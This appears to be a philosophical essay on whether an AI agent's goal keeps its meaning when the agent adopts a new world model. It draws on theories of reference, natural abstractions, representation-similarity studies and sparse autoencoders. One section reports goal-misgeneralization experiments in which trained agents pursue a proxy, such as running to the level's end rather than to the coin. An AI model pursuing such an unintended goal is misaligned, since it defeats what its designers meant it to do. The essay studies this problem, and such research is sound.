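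In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) argues that more observations would not single out one interpretation. His main example is the mathematical notion of a set. Even if we knew the probability of every observable result of every possible action, which is more than any real agent's world model could supply, unintended interpretations would still fit. Facts about what an instrument would have shown in another place don't exclude them either, because "would have" also needs an interpretation.

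Putnam also gave a permutation argument similar to Quine's. In one version, he reinterprets "cat" and "mat" so that "a cat is on a mat" stays true in exactly the same possible worlds. In worlds where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" refers to trees. In worlds where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual referents. In all other worlds, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" refers to quarks, and the sentence is false because no cherry is on a quark.

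The permutation argument is less worrying for goals than the model-theoretic one. A robot that wants a cat to be on a mat would aim for the same possible worlds even if a permutation changed what the words refer to. The model-theoretic argument requires only that the theory's sentences be true of the actual world. A goal also has to rank outcomes that never happen, and two interpretations that agree about the actual world could rank those outcomes differently.

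The obvious objection to Putnam is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, cause us to use the word. Putnam replied that it is just as puzzling how "causes" can refer to one particular relation as how "cat" can refer to cats. In the words of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causality becomes "just another relation, and hence open to interpretation". Philosophers call this the "just more theory" reply because it treats a causal theory of reference as more sentences to interpret.

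The reply is unconvincing as it stands. Causal theorists think that causation itself fixes reference, not sentences about causation. In the two-room example, the lamp affects the camera whether or not the agent has a word for "cause". Kulic similarly argues that constraints from outside the language defeat the permutation strategy. Putnam could still ask which of the many causal relations between cats and speakers fixes reference, and why. The qua problem showed that this is a reasonable question. Answering it requires a better theory of reference, but the question does not prove that no such theory is possible.

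Putnam gives a less exotic example, which involves translating between theories. A straight line can be described as containing points, or as containing only segments, in which case a "point" is a set of ever shorter segments that converge on a location. The segments could have lengths 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, or 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on. These are different sets, and nothing in either description makes one of them the correct translation. An agent whose goal was to reach a certain point could translate "point" either way and would end up in the same place.

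### Trading beliefs against values

An agent's choices leave a different kind of freedom, even if we agree on what all its words refer to. Let P(w) be the probability it assigns to world w, and let U(o) be the utility of outcome o. If action a in world w leads to outcome r(a, w), the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ P(w) U(r(a, w)),

where the sum runs over all the worlds. Now choose any positive factor f(w) for each world. Multiply the probability of each world by its factor, then divide all the results by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1. Finally, divide the utility of every outcome in that world by f(w). The new expected utility is

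Σ (P(w) f(w)/Z) · (U(r(a, w))/f(w)) = (1/Z) Σ P(w) U(r(a, w)).

The factors cancel. Every action's expected utility has been divided by the same positive number, so their order is the same.

Suppose that a diamond-making machine can dig for coal under a northern hill or a southern one, and that only one of them has any. If the northern hill has the coal, digging there yields 10 diamonds. If the southern hill has it, digging there yields 8. The factor is 4 for the world with northern coal and 1 for the other, which makes Z equal to 2.5:

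| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the coal is in the north | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability that the coal is in the south | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Utility of each northern diamond | 1 | 0.25 |
| Utility of each southern diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Expected utility of digging in the north | 5 | 2 |
| Expected utility of digging in the south | 4 | 1.6 |

In the first description, the machine values all diamonds equally and has no idea where the coal is. In the second, it is fairly sure the coal is in the north but cares much less about northern diamonds. Both imply it will dig in the north. They would still agree after a geological survey, because Bayes' rule would multiply the probabilities that the two descriptions assign to each world by the same amount.

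The calculation assumes that the outcome reveals which world the machine is in. The second utility function has to give northern and southern diamonds different values, which it can do only if the outcome includes where they came from. If the machine's utility depended only on the number of diamonds in a vault, the second description would be impossible. Savage's theorem gets unique probabilities from choices by making a similar assumption, that an outcome has the same value in every state. But the agent's choices alone can't establish that assumption, because it is about what the agent values.

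There is a related freedom in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, from which Demski takes his mathematics, because different probabilities and desirabilities can fit the same preferences. We can draw each event as an arrow whose horizontal distance is its probability P and whose vertical distance is P times its desirability, so that the arrow's slope is the desirability. If we rotate all the arrows by the same small angle, the probabilities and desirabilities change, but the order of the slopes stays the same as long as every arrow still points to the right. A participant in the online discussion *probability is real and value is complex* calls this "wiggle room" between probability and preference. It is not visible in the more usual theory of expected utility, which takes the probabilities as given.

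Someone who could read the machine's code might find 0.5 stored as the probability of northern coal, which would favour the first description. So this freedom limits what we can learn from behaviour, but it doesn't show that the machine has no definite goal.

### The old model had the same problem

These arguments show that structure alone doesn't distinguish the two rooms and that choices alone don't separate values from beliefs, so neither is enough to fix content. To conclude that nothing fixes content, we would also need to rule out every other kind of fact, including causal contact with particular things and the fact that some categories are more natural than others.

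Like the argument about quus, these arguments apply even to an agent that never replaces its model. Before the agent in the two rooms changed its labels, its model already fitted the building in two ways, with A as the east room or as the west room. If nothing made "A" refer to one room rather than the other, the goal had no definite content to lose. If something did, such as the designers having typed "A" while pointing to the east room, replacing the model doesn't undo that fact. The tie therefore doesn't support the dissolution thesis, but it does count against any version of the best-fit view that relies on structure alone.

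A single extra fact could be enough to choose between the maps. Suppose that, at the moment of replacement, the old model places the agent in room A and the new one places it in room X. If both are right, A and X are the same room, and the straight map is correct. De Blanc's sum leaves out the agent's location because it compares only the rules for movement and sensing.

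## What might single out one mapping

Knowing its location would let the agent work out which room is which, but the type-6 machine would need more general facts to determine whether "carbon" includes carbon-14. Some things may be better suited than others to be what a term refers to. The world may also contain patterns that every accurate model has to capture, and an agent's history may give its internal states a function.

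### Natural properties

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, took up G. H. Merrill's suggestion that the missing constraint on reference lies in the referents, not in speakers or the causes that link speakers to things. The members of any class, however miscellaneous, share some property, if only membership in the class. Properties in this broad sense "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well" (Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*). Lewis called a small minority of them perfectly natural, namely those that fundamental physics discovers, such as charge. Other properties are more natural the shorter the chain of definitions that connects them to the perfectly natural ones.

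Lewis's *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) ranks the class of silver things as more natural than the class of metal things, and green things as more natural than "grue" things, which are green before some date and blue afterwards. For Lewis, the correct interpretation of a language best balances making the speakers' theory true with giving their words natural referents. He expected this to leave some indeterminacy, since he thought time-slices of rabbits were only a little less natural than rabbits, if at all.

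The proposal offers an answer to Field's puzzle about "mass". Newtonian beliefs fit rest mass and relativistic mass about equally well, but relativistic mass is defined in terms of rest mass and speed relative to a frame of reference. Rest mass is therefore the more natural candidate for what "mass" referred to, and this answer doesn't require deciding which Newtonian beliefs mattered most.

Naturalness gives a less clear answer for "carbon". "Has six protons" is a shorter definition than "has six protons and six neutrons", which favours counting every isotope as carbon. But Lewis also explained naturalness as objective similarity, and that favours carbon-12 alone, because its nuclei resemble one another more closely than carbon nuclei in general.

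Lewis applied the idea to desires as well as words. Suppose a machine fills a vault with diamonds and seals it for ever. In one possible world the diamonds survive, and in another they crumble to dust unseen. The machine would have the same evidence and behave in the same way in both worlds, so we can swap their probabilities and values:

| | Probability that the diamonds survive | Probability that they crumble | Value if they survive | Value if they crumble | Expected value |
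|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interpretation | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Perverse interpretation | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |

The machine's behaviour can't rule out the perverse interpretation, on which it expects dust and wants it. Lewis ruled out such interpretations with a principle of charity, which favours attributing reasonable beliefs and desires, and he thought this principle depends on natural properties. For example, we should assume that a person wants a long life, not that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday. According to *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, naturalness matters to his theory of meaning only because it matters to his theory of rationality.

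Charity is a doubtful guide to what artificial agents want, because someone could build a machine to want grue things. Lewis allowed that a person can intend to follow an unnatural rule such as quus, but has to go out of their way to do so. A designer who wrote the date into the machine's code would presumably have done the equivalent.

### When the most natural referents are the wrong ones

Naturalness can't single out one of the two rooms, because they are exactly alike. In *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, Williams (2007) mentions similar symmetries in the complex numbers and in a universe that repeats itself, and thinks Lewis could accept a little indeterminacy there. He worries more that naturalness could single out an absurd interpretation as the correct one.

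Permutations like Putnam's seldom cause this trouble. To say that "cat" refers to the proxies of cats, we have to define cats and then define the proxies, so the deviant interpretation is normally longer than the ordinary one. Williams uses a deviant interpretation that doesn't start from the ordinary one:

1. Take a consistent theory that allows the world to contain only a finite number of things, n.
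2. Replace the things with the numbers from 0 to n − 1.
3. For each word, list the numbers it applies to, choosing the lists so that every sentence of the theory is true. A theorem of logic guarantees that this is possible.

If the theory consists only of the claims that something is a dog and something isn't, we can make it true using just the numbers 0 and 1, with "dog" applying to 0.

These lists would be enormous for a theory about everyday life, but their length doesn't depend on physics, whereas the length of the ordinary definitions does. Suppose that defining "dog" in terms of quarks takes 100 symbols, that the list of numbers takes 1,000, and that each further layer of particles beneath quarks adds 20 symbols to the definition. In a world with 46 further layers, the definition takes 1,020 symbols. Lewis's rule would then imply that "dog" refers to numbers, although people there keep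 dogs just as we do. Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean and sees no way to be sure that ours isn't one.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes naturalness will preserve a goal's content through a revolution in physics. If physicists found a new layer, carbon would turn out to be less natural than they had thought. Simple machines would be most at risk, because a short theory about a few things needs only short lists.

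One remedy is to accept that some large-scale properties are also perfectly natural, a view Williams (2011) calls macronaturalism in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*. He had earlier thought this a lot to accept for the sake of a theory of meaning. Another remedy, which assumes less, is to require real causal contact between terms and what they refer to. Numbers don't reflect light into cameras, so a camera-equipped machine's terms could not refer to them. Lewis preferred to make causation part of the speaker's theory, where it can be reinterpreted like everything else.

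Naturalness would then only have to choose among things the agent has been in contact with. The causal theory needs some way to make that choice, since every sample belongs to many kinds. Extra layers of physics would also do less harm, because they lengthen the definitions of both carbon and carbon-12, and the definition of carbon-12 would presumably still be longer.

### Patterns that every good model must capture

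Another proposal relies on shared abstractions instead of fundamental physics. *Natural Abstractions* summarises the natural abstraction hypothesis as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. The usual reason for believing it is that the world has a structure worth summarising in certain ways. If the hypothesis is true, an agent's old and new models would share many concepts because both are models of the same world.

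Wentworth and Lorell's theorem in *Natural Latents* makes part of this exact. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains what the parts have in common by a latent variable, one that the agent infers and doesn't observe directly. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

- *Mediation:* once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
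- *Redundancy:* either part is enough by itself to determine Λ.

For example, suppose a store holds equal numbers of carbon jars and nitrogen jars, with the isotopes in each jar thoroughly mixed. For simplicity, the carbon is half carbon-12 and half carbon-13, and the nitrogen is half nitrogen-14 and half nitrogen-15. Alice picks a jar at random and identifies one atom from the top (X₁) and one from the bottom (X₂).

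The chance that both atoms are carbon-12 is 1/8, but multiplying the separate chances gives only 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the atoms carry information about each other. Once Alice knows that the jar contains carbon, the chance that both are carbon-12 is 1/4, which is the product of the separate chances, 1/2 × 1/2. The element therefore satisfies mediation, and it also satisfies redundancy because either atom reveals it.

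Bob may use a different latent variable, such as the exact isotope of the top atom. This also satisfies mediation, and Alice can work out the element from it. By the theorem, she can always do this. If Bob's variable didn't determine the element, the two atoms would still share something it didn't explain. But Bob can't always work out his variable from Alice's, because knowing that the top atom was carbon isn't enough to determine its isotope.

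Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so Alice must be able to work out her variable from either one. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

Approximate versions also hold. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and records whether heads or tails came up more often in each batch. Seeing one batch leaves her, on average, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The coin's bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

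If Alice is the agent's old model and Bob its new one, the theorem gives a translation map φ without de Blanc's search for the best fit. His agent with a goal about temperature is an example. In a gas at equilibrium, we can work out the temperature from any sizeable portion, and distant portions are roughly independent once we know it. A new model that explains what the portions have in common must therefore contain something that determines the temperature, even if it doesn't contain atoms.

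### What the theorem leaves out

The guarantee covers only observations on which the models agree, and an agent usually replaces a model because the model made a wrong prediction. But the models needn't agree about everything, so the type-6 machine can use its observations of chemical bonds, which nuclear physics also predicts. An atom's element explains how it bonds, and carbon-14 bonds like other carbon, so on this approach carbon-14 counts as carbon.

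For "mass", the theorem gives much less. Repeated weighings of a body at rest would have a natural latent, but that latent could not distinguish rest mass from relativistic mass. At speeds where the two differ, the old and new models make different predictions, so the theorem doesn't apply. *An Ontology of Representations* describes the old and new concepts of mass as partially overlapping, which is a weaker relationship than a single stable latent would imply.

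A natural latent may also fail to exist. If two gauges agree nine times in ten, neither determines any fact about the other with certainty, so no variable satisfies both conditions exactly. There is also no natural latent that distinguishes the two rooms, because the agent's percepts never reveal which room it is in. Finally, the agents must agree on how to divide their observations into parts.

Which variable is natural also depends on the environment. If the carbon is sorted so that each jar contains a single isotope, knowing that a jar contains carbon no longer satisfies mediation, because the chance that both atoms are carbon-12 is 1/2, rather than the 1/4 it would be if they were independent. The natural latent is then the isotope. An agent that learned chemistry from isotope-sorted samples might therefore have different natural concepts from one that learned it from unsorted samples.

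*An Ontology of Representations* accepts the theorem but questions the larger hypothesis that the concepts we care about generally meet its conditions. It argues that even for a gas, getting from particles to quantities like temperature involves substantive choices. It also argues that AI systems learn from data that come through human instruments and reflect human interests, so if they converge on the same concepts, this may show only a shared viewpoint. A shared viewpoint might be enough for an agent that keeps the same sensors when it changes its model. But even translating every natural latent wouldn't settle what the goal was about, because the goal might concern something other than a natural latent, such as the isotope of the top atom.

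### History and function

A trainer could distinguish the two rooms by rewarding the agent only in the east one. Teleological theories of content generalise this idea. They hold that what an internal state represents depends on its function, which depends on what happened in the past.

The philosopher Fred Dretske started from indication, as when a tree's rings indicate its age. A state that merely indicates can't be mistaken, so Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Learning can create such a function. If a state comes to control an animal's movements because it indicates food, then indicating food becomes its function. The state can still occur when there is no food, and it then misrepresents. Ruth Millikan focused on the mechanisms that use the state. In her view, the state represents the condition that had to hold for those mechanisms to succeed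 on the past occasions that explain why they still exist.

Trained networks have a history of roughly this kind, because training strengthens the connections that led to reward. The type-6 machine has no such history because its designers wrote its goal by hand, so any function its "carbon" has comes from their intentions.

The standard objection uses the example of a frog, which snaps at small, dark, moving things. In its ancestors' ponds these were nearly always flies, but the frog will also snap at lead pellets. The state that triggers the snap might represent flies, food, or small dark moving things, and on the last reading a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection doesn't determine which reading is correct, because as long as the small dark things are flies, the frog catches the same things and leaves the same number of offspring on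 any of them.

Defenders reply that properties can occur together and still have different effects. The fly's darkness and movement set off the frog's visual cells, while its nutrients kept the frog alive. This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle which of these properties the frog's state represents. Millikan emphasises the nutrients and concludes that the state represents food. Karen Neander emphasised what the visual system responds to and concluded that it represents something small, dark and moving. They could agree on every fact about the frog's ancestors and still disagree about what the state represents.

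Training has the same problem. Suppose a robot learns to pick diamonds from a tray of diamonds and glass by using a probe that measures how well each piece conducts heat. Its trainer later adds moissanite, a crystal of silicon and carbon that conducts heat so well that simple probes can't distinguish it from diamond.

| What the robot's state might represent | Diamond | Glass | Moissanite |
|---|---|---|---|
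| Diamond | Yes | No | No |
| Stones that conduct heat very well | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stones the trainer rewards | Yes | No | Depends on the trainer |

Training involved only diamond and glass, where the three readings agree. Adding more kinds of stone would rule out some readings, but a new world model can always contain distinctions that never came up in training.

The robot's training history is more helpful for interpreting "carbon". As in Kitcher and Kyle Stanford's causal theory, the relevant features of the samples are the ones that made a difference. If the trainer rewarded the robot only for how samples burned or bonded, the number of neutrons made almost no difference, which favours the reading that includes every isotope.

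### A natural kind and an artefact

Diamond is a good candidate for a natural kind. It has a short definition in terms of protons and bonds, and we can learn a great deal about other diamonds from one sample. Naturalness and shared structure both separate it clearly from glass or moissanite. Its function helps less, because diamonds formed underground long before anyone had a use for them. The designers' purposes could still matter in borderline cases. If they wanted diamond for cutting tools, that purpose would exclude neopentane gas, which their formal definition includes.

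Paperclips are a somewhat natural category. Lewis put pencils in the same moderately natural group as cats and puddles, and Wentworth, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, uses a pencil as an everyday example of an abstraction. Each paperclip also has a sharp boundary between steel and air. Lewis made the same point about a cat called Bruce, whose boundary makes him a much better referent than the cat-shaped portion of assorted matter a few steps behind him.

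So naturalness can rule out wild interpretations of "paperclip", but it does little to decide whether a one-micron clip counts, because "bent wire of this shape" and "bent wire of this shape that can hold paper" are both fairly natural. Shared structure doesn't decide this either. Any clip from a box shows the design of the others, but that design includes both size and shape, and nothing in the box shows which of these makes them paperclips.

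Function is more helpful here. Manufacturers kept copying the design because clips held paper together. On an account like Millikan's, paperclips are therefore for holding paper, even after the machine has used up all the paper, just as a stopped heart is still for pumping blood. The micron clip could never have held paper, so it probably doesn't count as a paperclip. The plastic triangle that grips pages has the right function, but whether it is a paperclip or another kind of fastener remains open.

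A paperclip maximizer is a problem for this account because the machine replaces the manufacturers. If something is a paperclip when its maker intends it to be one, the machine could make a micron-sized clip count just by intending it to. If function depends on why makers copy a design, the machine will soon be copying clips because they count as paperclips, not because they hold paper. To avoid this circularity, we would have to define "paperclip" by the purposes of people in offices before the machine took over.

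Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested that paperclips seem most relevant to agents of roughly human intelligence and look less natural to more intelligent ones. If "less natural" means having a longer definition in fundamental physics, that length depends on physics rather than on the agent's intelligence, and a more intelligent agent only discovers what it is. The same discovery would also lengthen the definitions of diamonds and people.

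Taylor's suggestion is more plausible if it is about usefulness. An agent that could track every piece of steel might seldom need the concept of a paperclip to make predictions. But a concept's usefulness also depends on what the world contains, and a successful paperclip maximizer would fill its surroundings with paperclips.

Even if Taylor is right, an unnatural concept can still have a definite content. "Grue" is highly unnatural, yet it is clear which things are grue once we fix a date and the boundaries of the two colours. Naturalness would give less help in choosing between the possible meanings of "paperclip", so more would depend on what people had used paperclips for.

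## Evidence from trained neural networks

The designers of the type-6 machine wrote its utility function over the primitives of a world model. Today's AI developers instead train a neural network by adjusting its weights, often billions of numbers, until its outputs score well. Training produces any concepts or goals the network has, and no line of code defines "carbon" for it. But researchers can compare networks to see whether they share concepts, which would make it easier to transfer a goal from one model to another. They can also test what a network pursues when several goals would have earned it the same reward in training.

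### Do different networks share concepts?

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. We can compare two networks by which inputs each treats as similar, even though we can't compare their embeddings number by number. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

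Huh and colleagues compared pairs of networks by listing each input's nearest neighbours in both and finding the average fraction that the two lists share. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks shared more neighbours with one another. They also gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. With lists of ten neighbours, that would mean sharing 1.6 on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

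"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that networks converge because few representations work well for many tasks, larger networks are more likely to find them, and training favours simple solutions. If so, an agent's better model would usually resemble its old one, as de Blanc expected. But the paper acknowledges that specialised systems may not converge, and that some convergence may come from researchers' preference for human-like systems. Retraining can also reduce agreement. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did, but this agreement fell after further training to classify images.

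Similarity scores need a baseline because unrelated networks can look alike by chance. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two causes of inflated scores. On many measures, longer embeddings score higher even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deep networks because they offer more pairs. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and counted only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data.

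This correction removed most of the convergence that measures of overall structure had shown. Inputs still had similar neighbours in vision and language models, but the distances between inputs were not similar. For neighbour lists, the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of inputs. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs this is 0.01, so a score of 0.16 would be well above chance. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that better models are more alike only on this neighbour measure.

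Agreement about neighbours would help an agent find roughly where "diamond" belongs in a new model, but would help less in finding the boundary between diamond and other things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects that measures based on correlation can't solve the disjunction problem. Two networks could agree perfectly while both represented "diamond or moissanite", just as the frog's state might represent "fly or pellet". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but finds the Platonic version unclear, because events in the world are not representations and so representations could not converge to them.

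### Translating without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, went beyond measuring similarity and built translation maps. Their system, vec2vec, learns to turn one network's text embeddings into another's without seeing any text that both networks have embedded. It converts embeddings into a common space and then into the target network's format. Training pushes the translations to meet these conditions:

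- They should be hard to tell apart from the target network's real embeddings.
- An embedding should come back almost unchanged after a trip into the common space, or to the other network and back.
- Texts should be as similar to one another after translation as they were before.

This resembles de Blanc's pair of maps, one in each direction. For each pair of networks, the researchers used a million short passages per network, with none in common. They then translated new embeddings and checked whether the nearest real embedding in the target network came from the same text. The results for networks from different families were:

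| Texts | Number of candidates | Correct text nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Search questions and Wikipedia answers | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Questions and answers, to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

Random guessing among 8,192 candidates would succeed about 0.01 per cent of the time. For ordinary text, the pattern of similarities was enough to find the right match. The two rooms were exactly alike, so they had no such pattern. When the researchers dropped the condition about preserving similarities, accuracy for the pair of networks they tested fell from 91 per cent to about zero.

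The method was unstable, however. Only 3 of 15 training runs between networks from different families reached 80 per cent accuracy in the time allowed, and the main results come from the best of several runs. De Blanc's hill-climbing program had a similar problem with local optima. An agent that translated its own goal this way would need a way to tell a good run from a bad one.

Translation also lost detail. For each medical record, Jha and colleagues picked the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions and checked whether any was correct. With a network's own embeddings, at least one was correct for 76 to 100 per cent of records. After translation between families, this fell to between 9 and 36 per cent. On tweets, where the task was only to identify a broad topic, translated embeddings did about as well as the originals. An agent with a goal about diamonds needs the finer detail, since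 a translation that preserved only the broad topic of minerals would not distinguish diamonds from other minerals.

### Is there one right set of features?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to list a network's concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the original network's internal activity from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature might respond to adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes". If every autoencoder found the same features, researchers could hope to find the feature for "diamond" in an old network and match it to its counterpart in a new one.

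In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order for both and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of one autoencoder with those of the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. Only 42 per cent of features had a close partner. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

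Even with nine autoencoders to compare, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another autoencoder responded to stray characters inside longer words. But the result depends on the autoencoder's design. An older type gave more stable features, and earlier studies of that type, using autoencoders with fewer features, found that over 90 per cent of the features were shared.

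In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether the features that sparse autoencoders find are canonical, meaning unique, complete and indivisible. They compared autoencoders of different sizes on two language models. For GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder had no close counterpart in a smaller one with 768. Adding features like these to the smaller autoencoder generally improved its accuracy, so its original set of features was incomplete. They also cite an earlier finding that a larger autoencoder had features for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

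Larger lists had a different fault, which was that some of their features were compounds of simpler ones. The researchers trained another autoencoder on the features themselves, and it split the "Albert Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words beginning with E. Compounds form because autoencoders are trained to keep few features active. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but an autoencoder with nine, one for each combination, can describe a blue square using one feature instead of two. The decompositions were approximate and accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation in the features.

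Neither study shows that the networks lack definite concepts. Paulo and Belrose kept the network fixed and changed only the autoencoder they used to examine it, so the network behaved the same whichever list of features they obtained. But if a designer defined a goal as "make feature 12,314 as active as possible", the goal's content would depend on one training run of the autoencoder.

This method may be unable to recover some distinctions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs the data can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Newtonians weighing bodies at rest could not separate rest mass from relativistic mass for the same reason.

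### Why the mappings need limits

Another approach is to look for a known algorithm inside a network. Researchers guess which part of the network's activity holds one of the algorithm's variables, replace that part with its value from a different input, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Since a variable may be spread over many neurons, they first apply an alignment map, which transforms the activity so that the variable is in a separate part. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

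Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such limit the test is trivial. Any algorithm for a task fits any network, provided that:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room to lay out the algorithm's steps in the right order.
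5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because every input produces a distinct pattern of activity, an alignment map can act as a lookup table. It identifies the input from the pattern and works out what value the algorithm's variable would have. After the replacement, it selects a pattern of activity that leads to the output the algorithm requires, so the map itself carries out the algorithm. This is close to Newman's objection that someone free to define any relation can find any structure in a pile of stones.

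The experiments covered cases beyond the theorem, because some of the networks could not do the task. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must name the recipient, "Juana". With a flexible map, the algorithm fitted Pythia models perfectly even when their weights were random. With a linear map, the fit in the 410-million-parameter model became nearly perfect only at the end of training, and it improved roughly as the model got better at the task.

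The flexible maps failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that had not been used to learn them. Testing on new cases is therefore one way to tell a real match from a lookup table. A defender of the best-fit view could also require translation maps to succeed on new cases, although an agent that has just changed its model may have no new cases with known answers.

Researchers still have to judge how far to restrict the maps. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that the Platonic hypothesis is only that representations converge "up to some transform", and that methods differ in whether they allow shifts, changes of scale, rotations or other transforms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that some neuroscientists find linear maps too permissive and others find them too restrictive. It also reports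 that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Linear maps are therefore a sensible default for studying these networks, but this finding gives no reason to think that the correct translation of "carbon" must be linear.

### Goals that training leaves open

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reward and then changed the setting. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level, avoids obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Similarly, a simulated mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere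 else.

In a third experiment, the reward in training was a yellow line. The agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the goal in this test "ambiguous" and says that the agent misgeneralized only if the designer meant it to pursue lines. The paper also notes that an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so some apparent choices may be accidents.

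The reward could not have determined whether the agent learned "get the coin" or "reach the right-hand end", because both earned the same amount in every training level. The learning process determined this, and the result was the same when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent kept learning in the altered levels without reward information and reportedly came to pursue the coin.

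The original CoinRun agent's behaviour suggests that it had a determinate goal nobody yet knew, rather than an indeterminate one. Once training stops, the network is a fixed program, so its response to a moved coin is already settled. Langosco and colleagues treat the agent's goal as something to discover, and use its path through a level to assign probabilities to its possible goals. To test whether it was heading for the end wall or just moving right, they also let it pass through the wall. It went through and kept going in all 114 cases.

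The agent's critic complicates this answer. The critic estimates how much reward lies ahead, and it helped train the actor, the part that chooses moves. Although the designers rewarded the agent for reaching coins, the critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall before passing through it, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. During play only the actor matters, and it moved right, so the behaviour is definite. If training resumed in levels with permeable walls, however, the critic's estimates would influence what the actor learned next. There might then be no answer to whether the agent as a whole had the goal of moving right or of reaching the wall, because each description fits one part of it.

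Definite behaviour also doesn't establish that an agent has a definite goal. If the maze agent walked past an orange gem, that could be a mistake, or its goal might not include orange things. Waismann's open texture arises for networks as well as words, and Kripke's sceptic would add that we can't determine from a record of the agent's actions which of them are errors. Still, the coin experiments give no special reason to believe in indeterminacy. They show that reward alone did not determine what the agent would pursue, and that other features of training did.

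### Agents that replace their own models

None of these studies examines an agent that replaces its own world model while pursuing a goal. The embedding networks had no goals, and neither network in a pair was the other's successor. In the original coin experiments, the trained network stayed fixed while the levels changed. The agent that continued to learn in the altered levels is closer to this case, but those levels contained the same coins, walls and monsters, so it had no new kind of thing to classify.

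A more direct test could use simulated chemistry. Researchers would reward agents for making diamond while the agents' sensors could not detect atomic weight. They would then stop the rewards, add a sensor for atomic weight, and let each agent learn a model that included isotopes. Finally, they would offer each agent a choice between a diamond of pure carbon-12 and a slightly larger one of mixed isotopes.

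If agents with different random seeds split between the two, as Wilson's islanders did over the aeroplane, that would suggest their shared training did not determine the choice. If they all chose the larger diamond, something they had in common must have led them to include the other isotopes. But the experimenters would still need to check whether the agreement came from the old goal or from a bias in how the agents learned the new model, since such a bias could give every agent the same new goal.

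## Is the new content discovered or chosen?

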